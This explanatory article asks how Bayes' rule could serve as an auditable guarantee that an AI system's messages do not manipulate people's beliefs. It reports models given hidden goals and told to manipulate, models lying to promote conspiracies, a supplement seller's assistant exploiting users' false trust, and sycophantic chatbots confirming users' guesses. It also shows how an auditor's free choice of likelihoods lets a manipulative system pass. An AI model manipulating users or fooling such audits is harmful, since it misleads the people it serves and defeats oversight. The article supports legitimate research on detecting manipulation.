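# Verifying influence with Bayesian models of people when priors and likelihoods cannot be observed

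## What would a Bayesian guarantee about influence need to know?

A Bayesian guarantee about influence is a promise that an AI system's messages will move a person's beliefs only as far as Bayes' rule allows, within a stated tolerance. Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. The rationale is that a person who moves as far as the evidence supports has responded to reasons, while any movement beyond that needs another explanation, which could be manipulation.

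An auditor checks the guarantee by comparing the belief a person ended up with to the belief Bayes' rule would have given her. Calculating the second belief requires her prior, which is the probability she gave the hypothesis before the message. It also requires a likelihood, or model of the evidence, which is how probable the message was, in someone's view, if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. On the most natural reading of the guarantee, both inputs are her own beliefs, and most of the difficulty arises because the auditor cannot observe them.

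### How developers test for manipulation in 2026

Developers already test their models for manipulation without Bayesian methods. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, including a level for harmful manipulation that Google labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm can reasonably be expected. A very good tutor would also change beliefs systematically and substantially, so only the harm criterion distinguishes the manipulator from the tutor.

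In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read static cards arguing one side, and then rated the belief again. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others talked with one that had only the hidden goal.

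A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the first model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. On public policy, both versions strengthened beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. On investments, the instructed model strengthened beliefs more often than the goal-only version. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. So the number of tactics is a poor guide to how much people's beliefs change. We also can't infer the cause from the amount of change, because good arguments and manipulative ones both contribute to it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

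Asking people how the conversation felt does not help either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, the models moved average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it. Prompting the promoting model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its effect, but a selection of individually accurate statements can still mislead.

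Automated tests of influence, in which another language model usually plays the person, rank models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared the rankings that nine published methods gave the same fifteen models. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable methods was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the three reliable tests of manipulation it was only 0.03, or almost no agreement. This is partly because a model can score low by declining the task. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, but when it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

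There is a separate dispute about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but argues that nobody has found comparable effects in real-world use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. A chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy for eight weeks shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. These results help estimate the size of the threat, but they don't show whether any given shift was warranted, since the evidence may fully justify a large shift or fail to justify a tiny one.

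What is missing from all of this is a figure for how far the belief *should* have moved. Bayes' rule supplies one.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a supplement improves sleep. An assistant sends her a message about a trial in which people who took the supplement fell asleep sooner, and afterwards she thinks the chance is 60%. The probability she gave the hypothesis before the message (20%) is her prior, and the probability she gives it afterwards (60%) is her posterior.

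The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and her posterior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If she followed the rule, her likelihood ratio must have been 1.5/0.25 = 6, meaning she thought this message six times as probable from an assistant discussing a supplement that works as from one discussing a supplement that doesn't. Her two probabilities could have been 60% and 10%, or 30% and 5%, because the rule uses only their ratio.

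Likelihood ratios from separate messages multiply if the messages are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. A message with a ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of 3, in either order, shift her odds as much as a single message with a ratio of 6. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this odds form as its benchmark for people working with AI, and reports that they depart from it by carrying beliefs about the AI from one task into another where a rational agent would start afresh. Bayes' rule is therefore a standard for belief change here, although it describes people's actual updating poorly. A person can reach the wrong belief through her own habits of reasoning, even if the assistant does nothing to cause it.

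### What a formal guarantee consists of

The word "guarantee" has a fairly precise meaning in one branch of AI safety research. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
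- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action by the system and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification takes the world model and the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the guarantee holds if the result is in a range people have agreed to permit.

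The verifier needs a world model because without one it can only check relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. An auditor can check from the text alone that an assistant never writes the words *last chance*. Checking that it never moves a user further than the evidence supports requires knowing how the text changes the user's beliefs. The same message about the sleep trial might take one reader from 20% to 60% and leave another, who has seen a dozen such trials fail, at 20%. To account for both readers, the world model has to contain a model of the person, consisting of a prior and a rule that turns a prior and a message into a posterior.

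Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people are especially hard to model, and they doubt that we can presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model hold a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of a single prediction, and that the verifier check the specification against every behaviour in the set. Applying the same method to beliefs produces guarantees over sets of priors.

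Errors in the person model also compound over a conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues work out a simple case in which the world model is wrong with at most some fixed probability at each step. If that bound is 1% per message, a proof that the system behaves well throughout a 100-message conversation supports a confidence of only 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. Even a flawless proof has this limit, because it is about the model of the person and applies to the actual person only to the extent that the model is accurate.

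### The guarantee as a formula

Write p for the person's prior and q for her posterior. Write a for the probability of the message if the hypothesis is true, and b for its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule puts the posterior at pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). A Bayesian guarantee with tolerance ε then requires, for every message the system sends:

−ε ≤ q − pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) ≤ ε

With p = 0.2, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the fraction is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. The user's actual posterior is also 0.6, so the gap is zero and the message passes at any tolerance.

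The condition rules out moving the user too little as well as too much. An assistant that buries a warning in the ninth paragraph, so that the user barely reacts to it, violates the condition, as does one that exaggerates. An auditor who worries only about the user being moved too much can keep just that half of the condition.

Whether a message passes can depend on whether the tolerance is set on probabilities or on odds. Suppose ε is 0.05, or five percentage points, and a message with no evidential value moves someone from 1% to 5% on the hypothesis that her doctor is lying to her. The message passes, although her odds have risen more than fivefold. An auditor can avoid this by requiring the factor by which a person's odds moved to be within, say, a factor of 1.25 of a/b. The message about the doctor then fails, because its likelihood ratio is 1. For a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds may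 move by a factor of 4.8 to 7.5, so the user who started at 20% may end anywhere between about 55% and 65%.

### Whose likelihood?

The formula leaves open whose view of the evidence a and b express. Two answers are reasonable, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same message.

Under the subjective standard, the auditor judges the guarantee with the person's own prior and likelihood. Under the accurate standard, the auditor keeps the person's prior but takes a and b from how the system actually produces messages.

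Suppose the company that runs the assistant also sells the supplement. The assistant can find a favourable trial for almost any product, and it mentions one 90% of the time whether or not the product works. The user doesn't know this. She thinks the assistant is a neutral source that would mention a favourable trial 60% of the time if the product works and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

| Standard | Prior | Message if true | Message if false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior Bayes' rule gives | Gap from her 60% |
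| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | 20% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% | 0 points |
| Accurate | 20% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% | 40 points |

The user reasons correctly under her own model of the evidence, so the message passes the subjective standard. The message carries no information about the supplement, so it fails the accurate standard by 40 points. The trial may be real, but the user's model is misspecified, meaning that it differs from the process that produces the messages.

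Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, get the same result without a dishonest seller, from a chatbot that merely agrees too much. A user states her current hypothesis, and the chatbot generates examples that fit it instead of drawing them from the real world. The user takes the examples for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Since she picks the hypothesis according to her own beliefs, and the chatbot picks examples according to the hypothesis, examples turn up as often as her beliefs predict. On average, then, her posterior equals her prior and she gets no closer to the truth. But an individual user sees one example after another that fits what she said, and grows steadily more confident. In the supplement case, two messages that she reads as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would take her odds from 0.25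 to 9, which is a probability of 90%. If the assistant would have sent both messages regardless, the accurate standard leaves her probability at 20%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people who had to guess a rule behind triples of numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Among people who saw triples from a fixed list that ignored their guesses, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it when an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose the triples, and 8.4% when the chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The unmodified chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic prompting did. When triples were chosen to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly better than the confirming version and a weaker effect than the theory suggests. The experiment shows that a chatbot's way of choosing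 examples can keep people from finding the truth. But it recorded only guesses and confidence, not likelihoods, so it can't show whether participants' growing confidence was Bayesian given their own priors and likelihoods.

The accurate standard catches the seller's assistant, and a guarantee that passes a system exploiting a user's false beliefs about that very system is not worth much. But the accurate standard can also fail an honest assistant. Suppose an honest assistant's messages carry a likelihood ratio of 6, and a suspicious user treats them as worthless and stays at 20%. Bayes' rule with the true process gives 60%, so the accurate standard records a 40-point failure, although the assistant did nothing wrong and the user reasoned correctly from what she believed about it. The subjective standard passes this case. A developer would have to decide which kind of error to be responsible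 for, and possibly take on a duty to correct users' beliefs about the assistant.

### What the auditor can see

The two standards also differ in what an auditor has to find out.

| Quantity | In the example | Can the auditor see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | Description of a sleep trial | Yes, in the logs |
| Posterior | 60% | Only as the user reports it |
| Prior | 20% | No; a report made before the message is a measurement of it, with some error |
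| User's own likelihood | 60% and 10% | No |
| True message process | 90% and 90% | Sometimes, by running the system many times |

The last row shows the accurate standard's practical advantage. An auditor with access to the assistant can ask it about a thousand supplements that work and a thousand that don't, and count how often it sends the favourable message in each group. This requires cases whose answers are already known, so it suits supplements better than disputed questions of economic policy. The auditor still can't observe the user's prior. If the auditor has established that the message is worthless as evidence, and sees only that the user now gives the supplement a 60% chance of working, the user could have started at 20% or at 60%. The guarantee has failed badly in the first case, while the message had no effect on her in the second.

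Statisticians have a vocabulary for this situation. A quantity is *identified* if the data that one could observe would fix it uniquely, and *partially identified* if they would only narrow it to a set of values. For the user who ends at 60%, and assuming that she followed Bayes' rule:

- If her prior was 20%, her likelihood ratio was 1.5/0.25 = 6. It is identified.
- If her prior was somewhere between 10% and 30%, her likelihood ratio was somewhere between 3.5 and 13.5. It is partially identified.

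More data of the same kind may not help. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a parallel problem in reward learning, where the aim is to infer what people want from data such as their behaviour. They note that most sources of data do not uniquely determine a person's reward function, even with infinite data.

The two lines above assume that the user followed Bayes' rule, which is what the auditor wants to check. This is a serious problem for the subjective standard. The ratio of 6 came from working backwards from her posterior, so it can't be evidence that the posterior was right. An auditor needs to get the likelihood from somewhere else. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations when they don't know the data-generating process (DGP) behind them, runs into the same difficulty. The paper acknowledges that the appropriate Bayesian benchmark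 is not obvious in such a setting, because with unrestricted likelihoods almost any change of belief has some Bayesian explanation.

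## Can any change of belief be made to look Bayesian?

Almost any change of belief can be made to look Bayesian. To rationalize a change is to find a prior and a likelihood under which it obeys Bayes' rule. Even if the auditor already knows the prior, a suitable likelihood always exists as long as the person was not completely certain either way at the start.

### Rationalizing one person's change of mind

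The user who went from 20% to 60% on the supplement had a prior and a posterior for each of two states. Dividing the posterior by the prior gives 0.6/0.2 = 3 if the supplement works and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 if it doesn't. We can assume that, in her view, the message's probability in each state was proportional to that state's ratio. A probability can't exceed 1, so we divide both ratios by 3, which gives the message a probability of 1 if the supplement works and 1/6 if it doesn't.

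The recipe works because the priors cancel. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior p by the message's probability in that state, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If the message's probability is k × q/p, the product is p × k × q/p = kq. Since the posteriors q add up to 1, the products add up to k, and dividing by k leaves q.

The sum of the products is also the overall probability she gave to receiving the message. So k has a meaning of its own, and it is the only thing the auditor is still free to choose:

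| Overall probability of the message (k) | If the supplement works | If it doesn't | Her belief if the message had not come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33.3% | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 15.6% |

If the auditor knew k, only one likelihood would fit. The economists Bohren and Hauser have proved this in a more general setting.

Here k can't be larger than 1/3, because a larger k would push the message's probability above 1 in the state where the supplement works. In general, k can't exceed the smallest value of p/q over the states. For this user, p/q is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 if the supplement works and 0.8/0.4 = 2 if it doesn't. Larger changes of belief require messages that the person thought were less likely. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and goes from 1% to 99% must have thought she had at most about a 1% chance of receiving that message.

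The cap rarely rules out a Bayesian explanation, because the exact wording of any chatbot paragraph has a probability far below the cap. The cap is more restrictive when applied to a broad class of messages. All the messages that would have left this user at 60% or higher can't have had a combined probability above 1/3 in her view, or her prior would have been above 20%. If she was certain that the assistant would send some pitch that left her at 60%, no choice of likelihoods can make the change Bayesian. But the auditor can't see how certain she was, because that is part of her own model of the evidence.

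The recipe does fail when the prior gives a state zero probability and the posterior doesn't. For example, no message can move a Bayesian who is certain that the supplement is useless. This doesn't help the auditor much either, because a person who reports a 0% chance that the supplement works could be rounding down from 0.4%.

The same calculation works with more than two states. Suppose a user gives 10% to "works well", 30% to "works a little" and 60% to "does nothing", and a message moves her to 50%, 40% and 10%. The ratios q/p are 5, 1.33 and 0.17, so the message's overall probability can be at most 1/5. At that cap, the message has probabilities of 100%, 26.7% and 3.3% in the three states.

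Following a user through a conversation does not show whether her updates are Bayesian either. If her belief goes from 20% to 60%, then to 10%, then to 90%, likelihood ratios of 6, 0.074 and 81 explain every step. Someone whose beliefs swing wildly with each message can therefore look just as Bayesian as someone who settles on an answer.

### Diaconis and Zabell's theorem

The general result came out of a puzzle in the philosophy of probability. On the standard Bayesian account, a person who learns a proposition should *conditionalize* on it, replacing her old probabilities with her probabilities given that proposition. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that people often learn without being able to state what they learned. Someone who glimpses a piece of furniture in a dim room may become more confident that it is green, even though she could not write a sentence that captures what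 she saw.

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, asked when a shift of this kind could still have come from conditionalizing, if we allow propositions that are missing from the person's own description of the world. In the supplement example, her description contains only "works" and "doesn't work". A larger description also records whether the message arrived, and she conditionalizes on its arrival. They proved that such a larger description exists if and only if there is a constant c with

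posterior ≤ c × prior, in every state.

For the supplement user the smallest such constant is 3, and its reciprocal is the cap of 1/3.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, notes that with finitely many states the condition requires only that whatever has positive probability afterwards had positive probability before. With infinitely many states, the condition can fail even when this requirement is met. Suppose someone's prior that a battery will last exactly n years is 1/2ⁿ, and her posterior is (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. Both are positive for every n. But the posterior is about 158 times the prior at 20 years and about 880,000 times the prior at 50, so no single constant covers every n, and the message would need a probability of zero. An auditor who asks people to choose from a finite list of answers will not encounter this problem.

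*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2023) states the same condition and shows what the person must believe if the message doesn't arrive. If the message has overall probability k, that belief must be (p − kq)/(1 − k), which gives the last column of the table above. At k = 1/3 it is zero, so not receiving the message would have convinced her that the supplement is useless. The logs don't record this belief, because she did receive the message, but every rationalization depends on it.

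### Rationalizing a whole population

Data on many people might help. An unusual message could explain a single user's jump in confidence, but it seems harder to explain how ten thousand users could all become more confident of the same thing.

*Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi 2021, revised 2024) shows that it isn't harder. The analyst in the model has far better data than any real auditor. Everyone shares one prior, which the analyst knows. Each person receives one private signal, drawn independently from the same distribution, and everyone interprets the signals in the same way. The analyst knows how often each signal really occurs and sees the exact distribution of posteriors. The true state is the same for everyone. The only thing the analyst doesn't know is how probable people thought the signals were.

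In the 2024 version, the theorem is that these observations are consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is a constant c with

average posterior ≤ c × prior, for every set of states.

This is Diaconis and Zabell's condition, with the population's average posterior in place of one person's posterior. If there are finitely many states and the prior gives each a positive probability, a suitable c always exists (one divided by the smallest prior probability will do), so Bayes' rule does not restrict the distribution of posteriors.

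The proof constructs the beliefs that people would need to have about the signals:

1. Give the signals that really occur a total probability of 1/c, in their true proportions. Each one leads to the posterior that the analyst observed.
2. Put the remaining probability, 1 − 1/c, on one extra signal that never occurs.
3. Let the belief after the extra signal be (c × prior − average posterior)/(c − 1). The condition on c ensures that this never goes below zero.

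Averaging the posteriors over all the signals, using the probabilities people give them, now returns the prior, so everyone is following Bayes' rule. (If c = 1, the average posterior already equals the prior, so the extra signal is unnecessary.) The converse also holds, because Bayes' rule can't be applied to a signal that people thought impossible. They must therefore have given some weight to every signal that occurs, which limits how far the average posterior can exceed the prior.

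Molavi's own example starts everyone at 50%. A quarter of the people then rise to 80%, and the rest become certain that the hypothesis is true. Nobody's belief falls. If people thought that only these two signals were possible, no likelihood would fit, because they would have known in advance that they were going to become more confident and should have been more confident already. With a third signal, the following beliefs work:

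| | Signal leading to 80% | Signal leading to 100% | Signal that never comes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis true | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Hypothesis false | 6.25% | 0% | 43.75% |

The six entries are joint probabilities and add up to 100%. These people thought there was a 43.75% chance of receiving conclusive evidence against the hypothesis, but none of them received it.

For a population of supplement users who all start at 20% and end at 60%, the smallest c in the proof is 3. Each user gave the favourable message a probability of 1/3 and gave the other 2/3 to something that would have ruled the supplement out, perhaps a report of a large trial that found no effect. This belief is plausible, since she may have assumed that a neutral assistant would warn her about a useless product. The seller's assistant never warns anybody, so every user hears the favourable message and reasonably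 takes the absence of a warning as good news.

Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian way of updating is observationally equivalent to Bayesian updating by people with mistaken beliefs about the signals. For example, users might become more confident in a product after every message about it, whether praise or criticism. This looks like a bias, but perfect Bayesians who had expected much harsher criticism would respond the same way. Molavi's assumptions about the data only make non-Bayesians easier to detect, so an auditor with noisy reports from a mixed group of users would find it harder.

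### Two conditions that rule something out

Molavi's proof depends on the extra signal, so one way to get a testable theory is to forbid that signal. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) find that "anything goes" in laboratory data without restrictions on how subjects understand the experiment. Every pattern of behaviour then fits standard updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or stubbornness. Standard updating rules out some patterns once the experiment limits what subjects could have been expecting, for instance by generating the information in front of them.

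The restriction is that the prior must be a weighted average of the posteriors that actually occur, with a positive weight on each. The weights are the probabilities the person assigned to the outcomes, and the analyst may choose them freely. This adds to Molavi's setting the assumption that people thought only the signals that do occur were possible, though they may be badly wrong about the frequencies. Huttegger proves a closely related result for a person with a fixed list of possible posteriors, where some of the weights may be zero.

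A stricter condition requires the posteriors to average to the prior when weighted by how often they really occur. Lipnowski and Ravid trace it to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games and Kamenica and Gentzkow's work on persuasion, among others. It follows from Bayes' rule. If the prior is p and a signal has probability a when the claim is true, the signal's overall probability times the posterior it produces is pa. Adding this up over all the signals gives p, because the values of a add up to 1. Conversely, any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some set of signals. Molavi shows that the stricter condition adds the assumption that people have correct expectations of how often each signal arrives.

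So all three conditions ask whether the prior is a weighted average of posteriors. Molavi allows any weights and a posterior that nobody ends up with. Shmaya and Yariv allow any positive weights but only posteriors that occur, while the averaging condition also fixes the weights at the observed frequencies. Here is how they treat three populations that start at 20%:

| Where the users end up | Molavi | Shmaya and Yariv | Posteriors average to the prior |
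| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 60% | Pass | Fail | Fail (average 60%) |
| 60% of users at 60%, the rest at 10% | Pass | Pass | Fail (average 40%) |
| 20% of users at 60%, the rest at 10% | Pass | Pass | Pass (average 20%) |

Both stricter conditions catch the population that moved to 60% together, but the other two rows show why an auditor should not simply adopt the averaging condition.

The middle row could come from an honest assistant with well-informed users. Suppose the assistant mentions a favourable trial 60% of the time if a supplement works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and the users know this. If this supplement works, 60% of users hear about the trial and rise to 60%, while the others hear nothing and correctly fall to 10%. The average rises to 40% because the evidence tends to point towards the truth. For a supplement that doesn't work, the average would fall to 15%.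 The average stays at 20% only across many supplements, a fifth of which work. An auditor who checks whether the average stays at 20% on one true claim will therefore fail a system for informing people.

The opposite error is possible in the bottom row. An assistant could pick a fifth of its users at random and send them the favourable message, whether or not the supplement works. If users believe the 60% and 10% figures, they expect the message 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% of the time, which is how often they receive it. The posteriors average to the prior even though the message is worthless as evidence. Under the accurate standard, every user should have stayed at 20%.

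The averaging condition also assumes that a person has a single prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies people who hold a set of priors and update each one separately, and finds that a version of the condition holds for them only if the set has a particular structure. For a person with one prior, the condition is still a useful consequence of Bayes' rule, and Augenblick and Rabin's test of how much beliefs move over time relies on it.

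A failure is also hard to interpret. Shmaya and Yariv describe the analysis of laboratory data as a joint test of the theory of updating and of what subjects believe about the experiment. When a population fails, either the people didn't follow Bayes' rule or they had the wrong idea of what messages to expect. An auditor who wants to blame the assistant would need to know which happened, and even then the users could be at fault.

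### What a free likelihood does to an audit

The subjective standard requires the user's own likelihood, so if nobody has measured it, someone has to assume one. The table below applies three choices of likelihood to two users whose beliefs both start at 20%. One user's belief rises to 60% after a misleading sales pitch. The other user asks the assistant for a pharmacy's opening hours and stays at 20%.

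| Likelihood ratio the auditor picks | Posterior Bayes' rule gives | Gap for the user who reads the pitch | Gap for the user who asks about the pharmacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 60% | 0 points | −40 points |
| 1 | 20% | +40 points | 0 points |
| 1/6 | 4% | +56 points | +16 points |

An auditor who favors the company can pick a ratio of 6 for the pitch and 1 for the pharmacy, and the assistant passes both times with a gap of exactly zero. However strict the tolerance is, an auditor can do the same for any system and any change of belief, except changes that start at complete certainty.

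A hostile auditor can do the reverse, because varying the likelihood ratio can make Bayes' rule give any posterior strictly between 0% and 100%. If the auditor assigns a ratio of 6 to the pharmacy's opening hours, the assistant appears to have suppressed 40 percentage points of warranted belief change. Nobody would take that ratio seriously, but then the verdict on the assistant rests on the judgement that the ratio is implausible, and the calculation adds nothing to that judgement.

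Making the auditor commit to a likelihood ratio before seeing the logs would prevent the worst abuses, because the auditor could no longer work backwards from the answer to the ratio. But the ratio could still be wrong. Two honest auditors could commit to ratios of 2 and 6 for the same pitch, and from a prior of 20%, Bayes' rule would then give 33% and 60%.

A free prior causes a similar problem even when the likelihood is known, because dividing the posterior odds by any likelihood ratio above zero gives a prior that fits. But if the user reports her belief after every message, each report serves as the prior for the next message. Only the prior before the first message can then be chosen freely, whereas a free likelihood can be chosen again for every message.

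### Can the auditor exclude absurd likelihoods?

One objection is that a rationalizing likelihood may be one that no sensible person would hold, in which case an auditor could reject it. Suppose a countdown timer on a sales page raises someone's belief that a supplement works from 20% to 95%. Her odds have gone from 0.25 to 19, so to rationalize the change, she would have to think the timer 76 times as probable for a supplement that works as for one that doesn't.

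The objection is right that the existence of a Bayesian representation proves very little. Huttegger also asks whether superconditioning is too permissive, and concedes that the propositions in the larger description could be mere mathematical artifacts. In one example, a person can end up with either of two posteriors, each of which gives 90% probability to her holding the other one. Something is clearly wrong with her in either case, yet the shift counts as conditionalizing on something as long as her prior is a weighted average of the two. Huttegger concludes that such a representation is at best a necessary condition for rational learning.

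We have another reason to doubt that these likelihoods describe anything in a person's head. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* points out that a Bayesian must think of every possible signal before it arrives and have a view of its probability in each state, which is impossible if the information is unexpected. Even a patient who knows she is about to read a research paper on her condition may be unable to imagine all the results and methods it could contain. Much of what a chatbot writes is unexpected in this way, so a user may have had no likelihood for the message she received. The subjective standard would then have nothing to refer to.

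None of this gives the auditor a test. To exclude the timer's ratio of 76, the auditor needs a rule for which likelihoods are allowed, and any such rule is a substantial assumption. A maximum ratio of 10 for any single message seems sensible for sales pages, but an airline assistant's message that a flight has been cancelled could reasonably have a ratio in the thousands. The limit would have to vary by topic and source, and someone would have to justify each value.

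Another possible rule is that all users must read a given message in the same way. If one user then goes from 20% to 60% and another goes from 50% to 60%, their odds have moved by factors of 6 and 1.5, and no shared likelihood explains both. Lipnowski and Ravid find something similar in a related problem. An analyst who knows how hard it is for a person to acquire information, but places no restrictions on her preferences, can infer almost nothing about her choices from a single menu of options. The analyst can infer much more by comparing her choices across menus while holding her preferences fixed. The problem with requiring a shared likelihood is that people have good reasons to read a message differently, such as having seen many similar trials fail.

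A third rule would allow only likelihoods close to the message's true evidential value. This would exclude 76 for the timer, but the standard would no longer be subjective, since the user's own view would not count when it is far from the truth.

Molavi defends leaving the likelihood unrestricted by appealing to the statistician Leonard Savage, for whom probabilities were purely personal. On this view, we can judge how people revise their beliefs but not which beliefs they start with, including their beliefs about messages. There are good reasons to reject this view when trying to detect manipulation, but the guarantee then depends largely on the assumption that replaces it. A developer who reports that a system passed should therefore also report which likelihoods the auditor allowed and why.

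The 2021 version of Molavi's paper also describes a setting where this freedom disappears. If the analyst can restrict which signals people might have received, and can elicit their beliefs about everything in their model, including the signals, then the prior fully determines which posteriors are possible. Suppose the supplement user had said beforehand that a favourable trial was 30% probable if the supplement worked and 25% probable if it didn't. Her likelihood ratio would be 1.2, Bayes' rule would take her from 20% to about 23%, and the auditor could not make any choice that would account for the other 37 points.

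## Does this ambiguity arise in data on real people?

Yes, and because of it researchers have argued for decades about whether particular people were reasoning badly. Typically, a study finds that people change their beliefs in a way that looks plainly irrational, and someone later shows that Bayesians with certain assumptions about the evidence would have done the same.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

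In a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters were more convinced that it deters crime and opponents were more convinced that it doesn't. Psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have treated it as a clear case of irrationality.

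*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when two Bayesians' beliefs should move apart. If the two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis and differ only in their priors, they have the same likelihood ratio, so their beliefs must move in the same direction. This rules out opposite movements that bring their beliefs closer together as well as those that push them apart. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions when some other factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor.

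Trust in the source is one such factor. Suppose Ann and Ben both give a supplement a 50% chance of working, and the same assistant recommends it to both. They agree that there are two kinds of assistant. A neutral assistant recommends 60% of the supplements that work and 10% of those that don't. An assistant that is clearing unpopular stock recommends 30% of the supplements that work and 90% of those that don't. Ann and Ben disagree only about which kind this assistant is.

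| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the assistant is neutral | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a recommendation if the supplement works | 57% | 36% |
| Chance of a recommendation if it doesn't | 18% | 74% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.2 | 0.49 |
| Belief after one recommendation | 76% | 33% |
| Belief after a second, independent one | 79% | 18% |

They disagree after the first recommendation, and the second makes each of them more confident. Ordinary distrust would leave Ben at 50%. To fall below that, he must think the assistant recommends bad products more often than good ones. An auditor who saw only that Ben fell from 50% to 33% after a recommendation might attribute the drop to stubbornness or a clumsy sales pitch.

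Jern and colleagues explain the death penalty study in a similar way. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime. She also thinks that most experts disagree with her, and that when the experts are wrong, their biases make a study equally likely to come out either way. She can then dismiss the unfavourable study as a product of bias. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, reading both studies raises her belief in deterrence from 80% to about 88%, and lowers that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs from 20% to about 12%.

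They also built a second model, without biased researchers. In this model, people have beliefs about how strong the deterrent effect is and treat a result far from their expectations as noise. The supporter ends up at about 85% and the opponent at about 15%. Both models reproduce most of the pattern in the 1979 data, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that either is correct. They conclude that the data can't establish irrationality, because nobody recorded what the participants assumed about research on the death penalty.

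This result doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities. The two simulated Bayesians also moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials when the probabilities were drawn at random, 20,000 times for each setting, for three kinds of relationship between the hypothesis, the evidence and the other factor.

They then ran an experiment in which they supplied the assumptions. The 417 participants saw a chart showing how common each of four diseases was among patients with certain symptoms. They judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result that went against the likelier class pointed to a very rare disease, so a Bayesian would dismiss it and become more certain. Among participants who were reminded that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named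 only the class. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become *less* certain. Participants' priors shifted their reactions in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, but many participants reacted in some other way.

This defence can cover only some polarization. Before Ben hears from the assistant, he thinks there is a 55% chance of a recommendation, which would lower his belief to 33%, and a 45% chance of no recommendation, which would raise it to 71%. These average to his prior of 50%, as Bayes' rule requires, so he can't predict which way he will move. *Rational Polarization* concludes that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, polarization that a person can see coming is irrational, whatever she believes and whomever she trusts. It accepts that people do polarize predictably, and defends them by rejecting those assumptions.

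### Political bias or distrust?

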